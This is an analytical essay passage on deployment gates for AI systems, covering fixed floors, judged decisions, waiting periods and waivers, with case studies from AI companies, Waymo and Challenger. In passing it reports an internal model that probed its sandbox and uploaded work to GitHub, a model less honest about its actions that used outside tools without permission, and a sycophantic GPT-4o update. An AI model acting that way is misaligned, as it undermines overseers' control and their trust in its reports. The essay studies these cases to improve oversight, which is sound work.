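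xAI soon had to apply the limit to Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming. It wrote that the model's MASK results raised no serious concerns, because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that the limit applied to deployment in general, with no exception for particular uses. Perhaps honesty does matter less in a coding tool, but xAI could have written that exception into its framework before it had the results. By reasoning about the threshold afterwards, it treated the limit as an indicator.

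The framework has also changed quickly. xAI (2025) issued a version on 31 December to comply with California's frontier AI law, and said this version set quantitative thresholds. xAI (2026) issued another, which took effect on 30 June. Checking a Grok model against xAI's limits therefore requires knowing which version applied when the model was released.

### OpenAI's capability thresholds

OpenAI's main floors rest on capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of its framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, each with a High and a Critical threshold. For example, a model is High in the biological and chemical category if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who is trying to make a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous threat,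 or could carry out the whole process of making such a threat without human help once connected to the right equipment.

Reaching High does not stop a release, but it adds conditions. OpenAI requires security controls for any High model, to protect it from theft and misuse. For biology and cybersecurity it also requires safeguards against misuse before releasing the model outside the company. A model that is High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment too, before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally. The floor for release therefore has the form

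$$\text{floor met} = (\text{capability below High}) \vee (\text{safeguards sufficient}).$$

OpenAI is stricter at the Critical level. It has not yet specified what safeguards would be good enough for a model at that level, and it promises to halt further development until it does, even if it plans to keep the model inside the company.

Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests with score levels fixed in advance. A low enough score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold such as High. A high score only leads to a closer look, which includes evidence from experts who try to draw out dangerous behaviour and longer tests by outsiders. OpenAI describes the final determination as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If OpenAI judges that the model is below High, the extra safeguards are not needed.

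This is still more than an indicator, because once OpenAI has classed a model as High, nobody at the gate can argue that safeguards are unnecessary for that launch. But people who want to avoid the safeguards then have a reason to push for a lower classification, and the same problem arises with any estimate behind a fixed limit. At OpenAI, the leadership can reject its safety advisers' recommendations.

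### Risk acceptance and completed tests under the EU Code

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must explain how they decide that a risk is acceptable. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, published an example framework drawn mainly from the Code. It separates the analysis of a risk from the decision to accept it, and has a section for models that are similarly safe to existing ones or safer. That comparison is reasonable if someone has properly assessed the older model, but a chain of such comparisons would have the same weakness as any relative floor.

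In OpenAI's version, each type of risk has tiers of capability, and the company adds a safety margin when assigning a model to a tier. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough protection. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI must write down why, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. This requirement is useful because the people who later monitor the model can see what to look for.

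The tiers are firmer for some risks than for others. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation, such as election interference, exploratory, and expects to handle that risk mainly by monitoring models after release. Most of its tiers for loss of control are also exploratory. The two OpenAI frameworks also define severe harm differently. For legal purposes, severe harm includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or \$1 billion of damage in one incident, while the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Saying that a model poses no risk of "severe harm" is therefore a much stronger claim under the legal definition.

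*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the Code's guidance that at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most of the risks and methods the Code covers. Among recent models, outside testers apparently had the longest documented access to GPT-5. METR had it for four weeks before its launch in August 2025, almost exactly 20 business days, and spent three of those weeks on active testing. If that was the longest access, testers of other recent models probably had less time than the Code suggests.

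A floor can require the developer to complete a test without setting a passing score, leaving the judges to assess the result. This suits evaluations that nobody knows how to reduce to a single number, such as a week of attempts by experts to misuse a model. However, a developer can easily meet such a floor with a hurried test, or by testing an early version that differs from the one for release. A good floor of this kind therefore specifies which version to test, the minimum effort, and when a test goes out of date. Naver, a South Korean developer, commits to a new evaluation every three months, or whenever a model's performance has increased sixfold.

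### How measurable the companies' floors are

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving lower scores for phrases such as "may consider" than for firm commitments. The overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

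Measurable thresholds were among the weakest points. Eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for setting numeric thresholds on risk, and typically relied on words such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". No developer scored above 10% for numeric thresholds on safeguards. Stelling and colleagues give the example of requiring that attempts to bypass a model's safeguards succeed less than 1% of the time, and found no developer with anything similar. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 restricted queries looks like an exception, though the researchers may have counted it as a limit on risk. No developer stated how likely a severe harm could be before it became unacceptable.

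A company can score low without being careless, because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a developer would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 75% on governance but only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting thresholds. Companies could therefore greatly improve their governance by copying one another, but they have little to copy yet on thresholds. This fits Koessler and colleagues' view that the science of estimating these risks is immature.

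The scores cover only what companies have written, so a developer may do better or worse in practice. Developers also get credit for having a threshold regardless of its quality, so a limit set far too high could score well. Some details are already out of date. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced the framework that had been scored and dropped its commitment to pause. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

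### Minimum waiting times

A waiting period is the easiest floor to check, because anyone who knows two dates can tell whether the developer kept to it. It also removes one reason to rush, since a team that cannot deploy a model before day 30 will not deploy it any sooner by squeezing three weeks of safety testing into one.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a minimum testing period before a developer may use a new model even inside the company. During training, the developer sends an auditor a hash of each version it may want to use, which is a short fingerprint of the model's exact contents. For a set number of days after that, it may use that version only for safety testing. The hash fixes when the clock started and prevents the developer from swapping in a different model later. The period would start at 10 days and might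 rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear in very long tasks or among large groups of agents, take longer to find.

The rule would cover any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. A developer could not avoid the rule by improving its model in many small steps, because the gap to the last fully tested model would keep growing.

The proposal's emergency exception is in effect a narrow waiver. If a model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained another that could counter it, the auditor can release that version early, for that incident only. A legislature or standards body would then confirm or revoke the decision. annawang also considered blocking further training during the wait but decided against it, partly because a block would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

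Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a waiting period for a different reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he opposes a general pause but wants to prevent AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can follow. A developer would be barred from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic is adopting a 14-day version as a voluntary first step.

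An outsider could check annawang's rule more easily than Anthropic's, because it would forbid every internal use except safety testing. Anthropic's rule forbids only research aimed at improving AI capabilities, so an outsider would have to know what each piece of work was for. For example, an engineer who uses the new model in the first week to speed up a data-processing tool might or might not be breaking Anthropic's rule, depending on the purpose of the work.

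Critics have mostly objected that the waits are too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quantify this objection using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In their calculation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers keep using the best model that has already finished its wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

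Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates of similar size for the Project itself. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both calculations come from the Project's own modelling, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, and Lifland stresses that the figures are very uncertain. The figures also don't measure the success of annawang's proposal, which would succeed if testers found a serious fault in the first ten days, even if AI progress did not slow at all.

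Which activities a delay blocks can matter more than how long it lasts. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying only the public release while development and internal use continue. The developer may then run its most dangerous systems for months before anyone outside has seen them. The retailer's agent does harm only when it deals with customers, so delaying the expansion is enough.

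### How floors fail

Some floors react too late because the measure lags behind the danger. Since 1991, American law has required bank regulators to take increasingly severe action as a bank's capital, its cushion against losses, falls below a series of fixed levels. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed these triggers in 2011, after a wave of bank failures, and found that they had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. A bank's capital tends to fall only after its loans have gone bad and it has recorded the losses, so by the time a trigger acts, it may be too late to save the bank. The office recommended that regulators consider adding triggers that respond earlier.

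One of the two parts of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement has the same problem. A model meets that part if AI progress runs at five times the 2024 pace for several months, so that a new generation might take only four weeks. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. If the company waited three months to be sure, it would already have developed about three generations at the speed the threshold is meant to prevent. The other part is a leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, which could give earlier warning but has no numerical cutoff. Early signs are often vaguer than late ones, so a gate may need a fixed floor for the late measure and a judged indicator for the early one.

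Tests can also become inadequate as models become more capable. In July 2026, OpenAI described a long-running model, used inside the company, that got around restrictions on access to outside systems. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment it worked in, and then uploaded its work to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up on the upload. Tests before deployment had missed failures of this kind, and OpenAI paused access to the model. Many safety controls check one action at a time. That was reasonable for assistants that took only a few steps, but a model that works for days can reach a forbidden result through steps that each look harmless.

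If every recent model passes a test, the models may therefore be safe, or the test may no longer detect their faults. The retailer can tell which by occasionally running its tests on an agent it has deliberately made worse. If that agent passes, the floor needs a new test before the next expansion.

Finally, people optimise for the test. Suppose the retailer tries 200 scripted tricks on its agent and ten of them work. The team trains the agent to resist those ten and runs the same scripts again. None works, which appears to show with 95% confidence that tricks succeed less than 1.5% of the time. But if the agent has learned nothing beyond those ten scripts, about one in 20 new tricks will still fool it. This can happen without any cheating, because good teams fix the faults they know about. The retailer can reduce the problem by having the auditors write new scripts for each decision and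 keep them from the team until the test is over.

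## The judged go decision

Once an AI system has met every floor, decision-makers must still judge whether there is a positive case that the remaining risk is acceptable, and how large a deployment step that case supports. For example, the retailer's agent might still misread requests in Spanish, or the retailer might have too few staff to help ten times as many confused customers.

### The burden of proof

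Judges can ask the team to show that an expansion is safe enough, or they can ask anyone with doubts to show that it is unsafe. Both approaches lead to the same decision when the evidence is conclusive. At most gates it isn't, so the decision depends largely on which side has the burden of proof.

In the retailer's two-week audit of 28,000 tasks, the agent meets the floor if it makes seven or fewer unauthorised changes, which shows with 95% confidence that its rate is below the limit of 5 per 10,000. An objector would need 21 or more to show with the same confidence that the rate is above the limit. A result between 8 and 20 shows neither, so it leads to a hold if the burden of proof is on the team and a go if it is on the objector. An agent whose true rate is 7 per 10,000 would pass about one time in a thousand with the burden on the team, and about six times in ten with the burden on the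 objector.

The retailer's floor puts the burden of proof on the team for this one harm. For every other harm, the judges have to impose that burden themselves, usually with much less evidence than 28,000 audited tasks. Suppose a wrong go is a hundred times as bad as a wrong hold, and the judges put the chance that the expansion is unsafe at 10%. The expected loss from going ahead is then about eleven times the expected loss from holding, even though the expansion is probably safe and no objector could prove it unsafe.

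The best-known reversal of the burden of proof came the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching because the boosters' rubber seals might fail in the cold. They later told the presidential commission on the accident that they had had to prove the launch unsafe, when reviews normally required proof that it was safe. They couldn't, partly because no shuttle had flown in such cold, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The lack of data was a good reason to wait, but it helped the case for launching because the burden was reversed.

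Putting the burden of proof on the team is also risky, because a judge could block any system by demanding proof that it will never do harm, which nobody can give. The team should only have to show which harms it considered, what evidence it has on each, how much risk remains, and how that compares with the risk from the clerks who do the work now. A judge who still wants a hold should be able to name the part of the case that is missing or weak.

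### Choosing the size of the step

A wrong go does less harm when the step is smaller, so a case too weak for the full expansion may be strong enough for part of it. Suppose the agent turns out to make 20 unauthorised changes per 10,000 tasks for new customers, who take a week to notice and complain. In that week, the agent makes 252 unauthorised changes if the retailer adds 18,000 tasks a day, but only 28 if it adds 2,000.

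This works because the delay is the same for both steps. If the retailer instead needs ten complaints before it can tell a fault from bad luck, at least ten customers suffer either way, and the smaller step mainly spreads the harm over more days.

OpenAI paused a long-running model that had got around its restrictions inside the company. It built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole runs, then restored only limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can predict every behaviour.

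Judges who don't want to say no may also use a small step as a compromise. If they respond to every weak case by approving half of what the team wanted, the agent still reaches full volume, just more slowly, so each step needs its own positive case.

### Waymo's readiness review

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published an unusually detailed account of how it makes such decisions. Waymo employees wrote *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), so it gives the company's view of its own process. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company reviews its readiness before it releases safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas or introduces new vehicles. The reviewers use twelve criteria.

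| Criterion | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and the measures against them |
| Cybersecurity | How difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the checks for each of its requirements |
| Collision avoidance | How it handles conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
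| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Test scores and expected rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations with a high potential for injury |
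| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each bug |
| Risk management | Open issues above "very low" risk, and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring on the road, and readiness to suspend the service |

Some of these criteria are much more numerical than others. For collision avoidance, Waymo sorts test scenarios into groups, each with its own minimum passing score. For vulnerable road users, staff qualitatively analyze notable events found under any of the criteria. Waymo then combines all the results qualitatively, because it thinks nobody can yet add such different risks into a single figure. The paper doesn't give Waymo's targets, so readers can't tell from it how demanding they are.

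The process starts before Waymo has a finished version to assess. Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before every cycle. Each criterion has an owner, an expert who maintains the method and recommends a target. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff turns these recommendations into guidance for the planned release. A Safety Board then approves the guidance, with or without changes.

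When a version is ready, each owner writes a report on its performance and presents it on the day of the review. Senior leaders can question the experts directly. The steering committee weighs the reports together and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then makes the decision. The Board can also consider measures outside the twelve criteria, since Waymo often tries out a new measure as background information before adding it to the formal review. Other staff separately check that the company can run the expanded service and respond to incidents.

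When the board approves the new version, it also decides how Waymo may use it. The board can exclude difficult conditions, such as denser fog. It sets how quickly the version spreads through the fleet, the maximum mileage, and how that mileage is divided among cities. The same rules can carry different risks in two cities if heavy rain is more common or less predictable in one of them.

A mileage cap limits the harm even if the board has misjudged the risk. Suppose the board expects one serious crash every ten million miles and allows two million miles. It then expects 0.2 serious crashes before it has to decide again. If the true rate is twice as high, the expected number is only 0.4.

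### Is Waymo's review a hybrid gate?

When a version misses a target, nothing in Waymo's published process requires the board to stop the expansion. Waymo does not rank its criteria, and Favarò and colleagues write that a single failing indicator seldom makes the risk unreasonable. They also write that single events have blocked whole deployments and restricted active ones, so one bad result can still stop an expansion.

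Waymo's published process is therefore closer to a judged go decision based on twelve groups of indicators than to a hybrid gate. The minimum scores for collision avoidance would be floors if the board treated them as binding, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the board does.

Waymo has good reasons to keep this freedom. A version may miss a target because the measure is new and unreliable. The board can also handle many misses by narrowing the expansion, for instance by excluding fog if the new version drives badly in it. But a company can keep much of that flexibility with floors if each one applies to a particular scope. A floor on driving in dense fog would stop only the expansions that include dense fog.

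The Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. If it decides that a missed target was unimportant, no rule in the published process prevents it from going ahead. That matters little while the board's judgement is sound, but a board under pressure to expand could explain away the targets that should restrain it.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model's behaviour was a problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

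OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to launch a model update. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the launch process measured it.

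OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". This put the burden of proof on the testers, whose only evidence was a feeling. The company launched the update because users had responded well, and later wrote that the launch was the wrong call.

Unease can be far from proof and still be a good reason to hold. Suppose that one update in ten is harmful, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of harmful updates and 20% of harmless ones. The chance that an update is harmful, given that the testers are uneasy, is then

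$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 31\%.$$

The update is probably harmless, so testers who had to show that it was harmful would fail. But holding it has the lower expected harm if a wrong go is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a wrong hold.

The good numbers were also weaker evidence than they looked. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which its user trials also count. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the model could have done well in the trial partly because it was sycophantic. The testers' opinion was valuable because it didn't depend on those ratings.

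After the rollback, OpenAI changed its launch rules. It promised that issues such as deception, hallucination, poor reliability and personality problems could block a launch, even if it could not measure them well and user trials looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. Testers' unease can now outweigh good metrics, but someone still has to judge how much unease justifies blocking a launch.

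Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the missing sycophancy test as a sign that OpenAI released the update too early. That criticism is fair because staff already knew of the risk. The case is weaker evidence about how far to trust testers in general. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it doesn't report how often testers disliked one that turned out to be harmless.

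### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model more capable than those it had released. It had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but did poorly on alignment tests, which measure how well a model's behavior matches what people want.

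Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to press on with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) likewise describes one evaluation of whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and another of how it reported its actions.

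It isn't publicly clear whether OpenAI held the model back because of a fixed criterion or a judgement. OpenAI's explanation, reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), suggests a threshold. But Jain's reported reasons are a comparison with the previous model and a conclusion that the new one was not reliable enough to release safely, and neither includes a required score. Zeff also traces the decision to concerns that researchers raised during testing. On balance, the decision looks more like a judgement, perhaps informed by internal targets. The 2025 launch rules would have been enough to justify the hold, since they cover both deception and reliability.

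The distinction matters for later models. If OpenAI has a fixed limit on deception, another model with the same score would also be held. If its staff decided that this much deception was unacceptable in this model, they could accept the same amount in a model that was more useful or faced stronger competition. If the standard is that each model do no worse than the previous one, it has the weaknesses of any relative floor.

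OpenAI will probably always have to use some judgement when deciding whether to deploy a model. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and the shortcomings of each. A floor on the fixed tests could block a clearly deceptive model from being deployed, but people would still have to interpret the other results.

OpenAI may also have given up fairly little by holding GPT-6.1. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the next Astra model, on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. A company with a successor close behind loses much less by holding a model than one with nothing else to release, so the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if it had more to lose. Jackson (2026) supports the decision in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* but objects that a private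 company should not be responsible for making it.

### When judgement beats the numbers

Research on hiring gives reason to be cautious about overruling good metrics, although the GPT-4o case might suggest that people should do it more often. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers remained free to hire against the rating. The firms introduced it in different places at different times, so the researchers could compare hiring with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed in their jobs about 15% longer.

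The researchers then looked at exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If these managers had made exceptions because they noticed something the test missed, their workers should have been at least as good as other managers' workers. The result suggests that many exceptions came from bias or error. But this is a correlation, and managers who often made exceptions may have differed in other ways. Staying in a job is also only one sign of a good hire.

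Sales forecasters had a better record, although it depended on whether they adjusted the forecasts up or down. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. Software at each company produced a forecast, which planners could change to reflect information the software lacked. In three of the four companies, the changes made the forecasts more accurate on average.

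Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often made the forecast worse. A planner probably needs a definite reason to change a forecast by a lot, whereas a small change may be little more than tinkering. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction. The researchers interpreted this as a general bias towards optimism.

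A judge who goes ahead despite a bad indicator is much like a planner who raises a forecast, and should have specific information that isn't reflected in the indicator, like the postal strike that explained the retailer's complaints. Holding despite good indicators is more like lowering a forecast. OpenAI's testers would have been making that kind of adjustment, although their information was vague.

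The comparison has limits, because planners learn how much the company sold whether they raised or lowered the forecast. Judges at a gate learn that a go decision was wrong when harm follows, but they may never learn that a hold was wrong, because they don't see how the system would have performed. They could therefore be too cautious for years without anyone noticing. The retailer could check for this by occasionally running a small, closely watched trial of a version it had held, provided the version met every floor.

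### Why people continue failing projects

Judges often review the same system several times, so by the third expansion they may have already approved it twice. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) tested how responsibility for an earlier decision affects a later one. In a role-playing exercise, 240 business students acted as a company executive investing research money. Some chose which of two divisions would receive \$10 million, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. All then saw how the chosen division had performed and split another \$20 million between the two divisions.

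Students who had picked a division that then did badly invested about \$13 million in it on average, while those who had inherited the same bad choice invested about \$9 million. Psychologists call this tendency to invest more in one's own failing choice escalating commitment. One explanation is that people want to show they were right the first time.

In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) gave experienced managers a simulated product launch, followed by results that called for ending it. Many managers wanted to continue anyway. Committing to a stopping rule before the results came in reduced this tendency, as did giving the decision to someone new.

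Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, found that people became less committed to a failing course when they had set minimum targets in advance, and when they were assessed on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out. A no-go floor is a minimum target set in advance, which gives it an advantage even over judges who are honest and well informed. If the retailer decides before an expansion that eight unauthorised changes will block the next one, nobody has to admit a mistake when the auditors find eight.

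Field evidence supports the second remedy. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the Credit Window*, followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. When senior managers left, the banks tended to set aside more money for bad loans and write more of them off. New managers may find it easier to admit their predecessors' mistakes. They may also take losses early, while they can still blame someone else, so some of the write-offs may have been excessive.

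Replacing the judge may not be enough if the new judge adopts the old one's beliefs. In *Stuck in the Past* (2006), Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin found that managers' early optimism about a product distorted how they used later bad news, and that this optimism explained why they persisted with the product better than their involvement in the original decision. A new judge at the retailer should therefore read the latest audit before reading why the head of operations approved the previous expansion. The head of operations will know more about the agent than any newcomer, and can answer questions at the gate without voting.

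## Overrides and written reasons

### Three ways to go against the numbers

The people at a gate will sometimes want to decide against what the measurements suggest. They may override an indicator, ask someone above them to waive a floor the agent missed, or hold the deployment even though the agent met every floor and all the indicators look good. These three cases need different rules, although people tend to call them all "overrides".

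Overrides and waivers need written reasons before the expansion starts. A hold breaks no rule, so the company should let it take effect at once and accept the written reasons a few days later. If judges had to finish a document before they could stop an expansion, a tired judge might let it through. The team still needs the reasons so that it knows what to fix.

Judges who mistake a waiver for an override can make a floor ineffective without anyone noticing. Suppose the 95% upper limit on the agent's rate of unauthorised changes is 5.2 per 10,000, just above the floor of 5, and the judges decide that this is close enough. They have waived the floor, but nobody requested a waiver, so the company's records show none.

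### Is a floor still a floor if someone can waive it?

A floor is supposed to stop an expansion regardless of what people think of the expansion. Even if the chief executive can waive it, the floor still restrains the retailer's judges if they can neither grant the waiver themselves nor count on getting one. Whether it is a real floor therefore depends on who can grant a waiver and how hard it is to get one. If the head of operations runs the gate and can also grant waivers, the floor is only an indicator. The same is true in practice if the chief executive grants every request within an hour.

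Companies rarely publish how often they grant exceptions, but Airbnb has done so for its product experiments, which test website changes on some users before launching them to everyone. PostHog's *Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained* uses Airbnb as a case study of "guardrails", which are checks for harm to measures that a team was not trying to improve. One Airbnb guardrail flags an experiment if it worsens an important measure, such as page load time, by more than an escalation threshold $t$. Another requires the experiment to be large enough that the uncertainty in its result is below a fraction $F$ of that threshold. Lowering $F$ means running the experiment for longer, as InfoQ (2021) explains, and halving $F$ takes about four times as many users. A third flags even small declines in especially sensitive measures, such as revenue, if they are statistically significant.

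At Airbnb, a flag on an experiment leads to a discussion rather than an automatic stop. The company's own account, *Designing Experimentation Guardrails* (Xifara, 2021), reported about 25 flagged experiments a month. After further analysis and discussion, teams launched about 80% of them and dropped the other five or so.

That is a reasonable rate for indicators, since most of these harms are small and Airbnb can reverse a bad change to its website. But floors waived at the same rate would stop few unsafe expansions. In the earlier set of 100 proposed expansions, the floors let through 6 of the 20 unsafe ones. If the chief executive waived four in five holds without being able to tell safe expansions from unsafe ones, about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones would get through.

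### The launch constraint before Challenger

NASA's space shuttle programme had strict requirements and a procedure for waiving them, and it still launched Challenger with a known fault in its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the boosters' steel segments, the second as a backup for the first. Tests in 1977 showed that the joints opened slightly under pressure, which could leave the second ring useless. In December 1982, managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project for NASA, reclassified the joint as one without a dependable backup.

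The joint no longer met a programme-wide rule that such systems must be able to suffer a failure and still end the mission safely. NASA's senior managers waived the rule in March 1983, days before the next launch. Two officials told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, though the man who signed it denied this. The waiver came from the right level, well above the booster project, but one of the people who granted it believed that the backup would still work in most cases. Documents at Marshall and at Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, still listed the joint as having a backup long afterwards.

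Hot gas then damaged the rings on flight after flight. In early 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a test showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA accepted the damage because of this margin of about 5%. On a shuttle launched in April 1985, gas eroded the first ring of a nozzle joint by 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum. That ring had apparently never sealed, and the gas had begun to erode the second.

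In July 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint. By Marshall's written definition, a constraint blocked launches until engineers had resolved the problem or had enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. The constraint was formally a floor, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. He told the Presidential Commission that a constraint meant his project had to "address" the problem at each pre-flight review by showing that the latest damage was within past experience. On this reading, each damaged ring made the next one easier to accept. Mulloy agreed when one commissioner suggested that the limits had risen along with the damage.

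Mulloy had imposed the constraint, could waive it, and was responsible for declaring the boosters ready. NASA's rules required constraints to go to the next level of management, but the two levels above Marshall knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. The constraint covered only the nozzle joint, but the joint that later failed was a field joint, which connects two booster segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that if the calculation of maximum damage had been wrong for one kind of joint, NASA should have doubted it for the other.

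Even this weak constraint disappeared from the records before Challenger flew. In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-standing problems. A Thiokol engineer wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, though nobody had fixed it. When the commission's chairman asked why, the engineer replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had rejected the proposal, but on 23 January 1986 staff wrongly recorded the problem as closed. Challenger took off five days later with no waiver on record.

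The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the commission, compared this to Russian roulette, because each safe return seemed to justify the next launch. Six safe flights are weak evidence of safety, because even if the damaged joints had a 1 in 25 chance of destroying a shuttle on each flight, all six would return about 78% of the time.

### The last evening

On 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time the next morning. The rings had been at 53°F on the coldest earlier launch, a year before, and soot had got past several of them. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. In a laboratory test, a ring at 75°F lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, and a ring at 50°F had still not regained contact after ten minutes. In the boosters, the backup ring was dependable only for about the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.

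According to the Presidential Commission, a conference call began at 8:45 pm, and Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended launching only if the rings were at 53°F or warmer. Mulloy objected that this amounted to a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch and might mean waiting until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the manufacturer's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty.

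During the break, two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for waiting and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Thiokol's senior vice-president asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol recommended the launch.

On the call, Boisjoly was asked to quantify the danger and could not. Lund later told the commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and said he had realised only days afterwards that the burden of proof had shifted.

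Better analysis might have met even this reversed burden. The managers compared the temperatures of only those flights that had damaged rings, and saw no pattern. The commission added the undamaged flights. Rings had shown heat damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all 4 of the flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 24 flights would all be among the seven with damage is

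$$\frac{\binom{7}{4}}{\binom{24}{4}} = \frac{35}{10{,}626} \approx 0.3\%.$$

This slightly overstates the evidence, because the dividing line between cold and warm flights comes from the same data. But the evidence is far stronger than the managers suggested when they called it "inconclusive".

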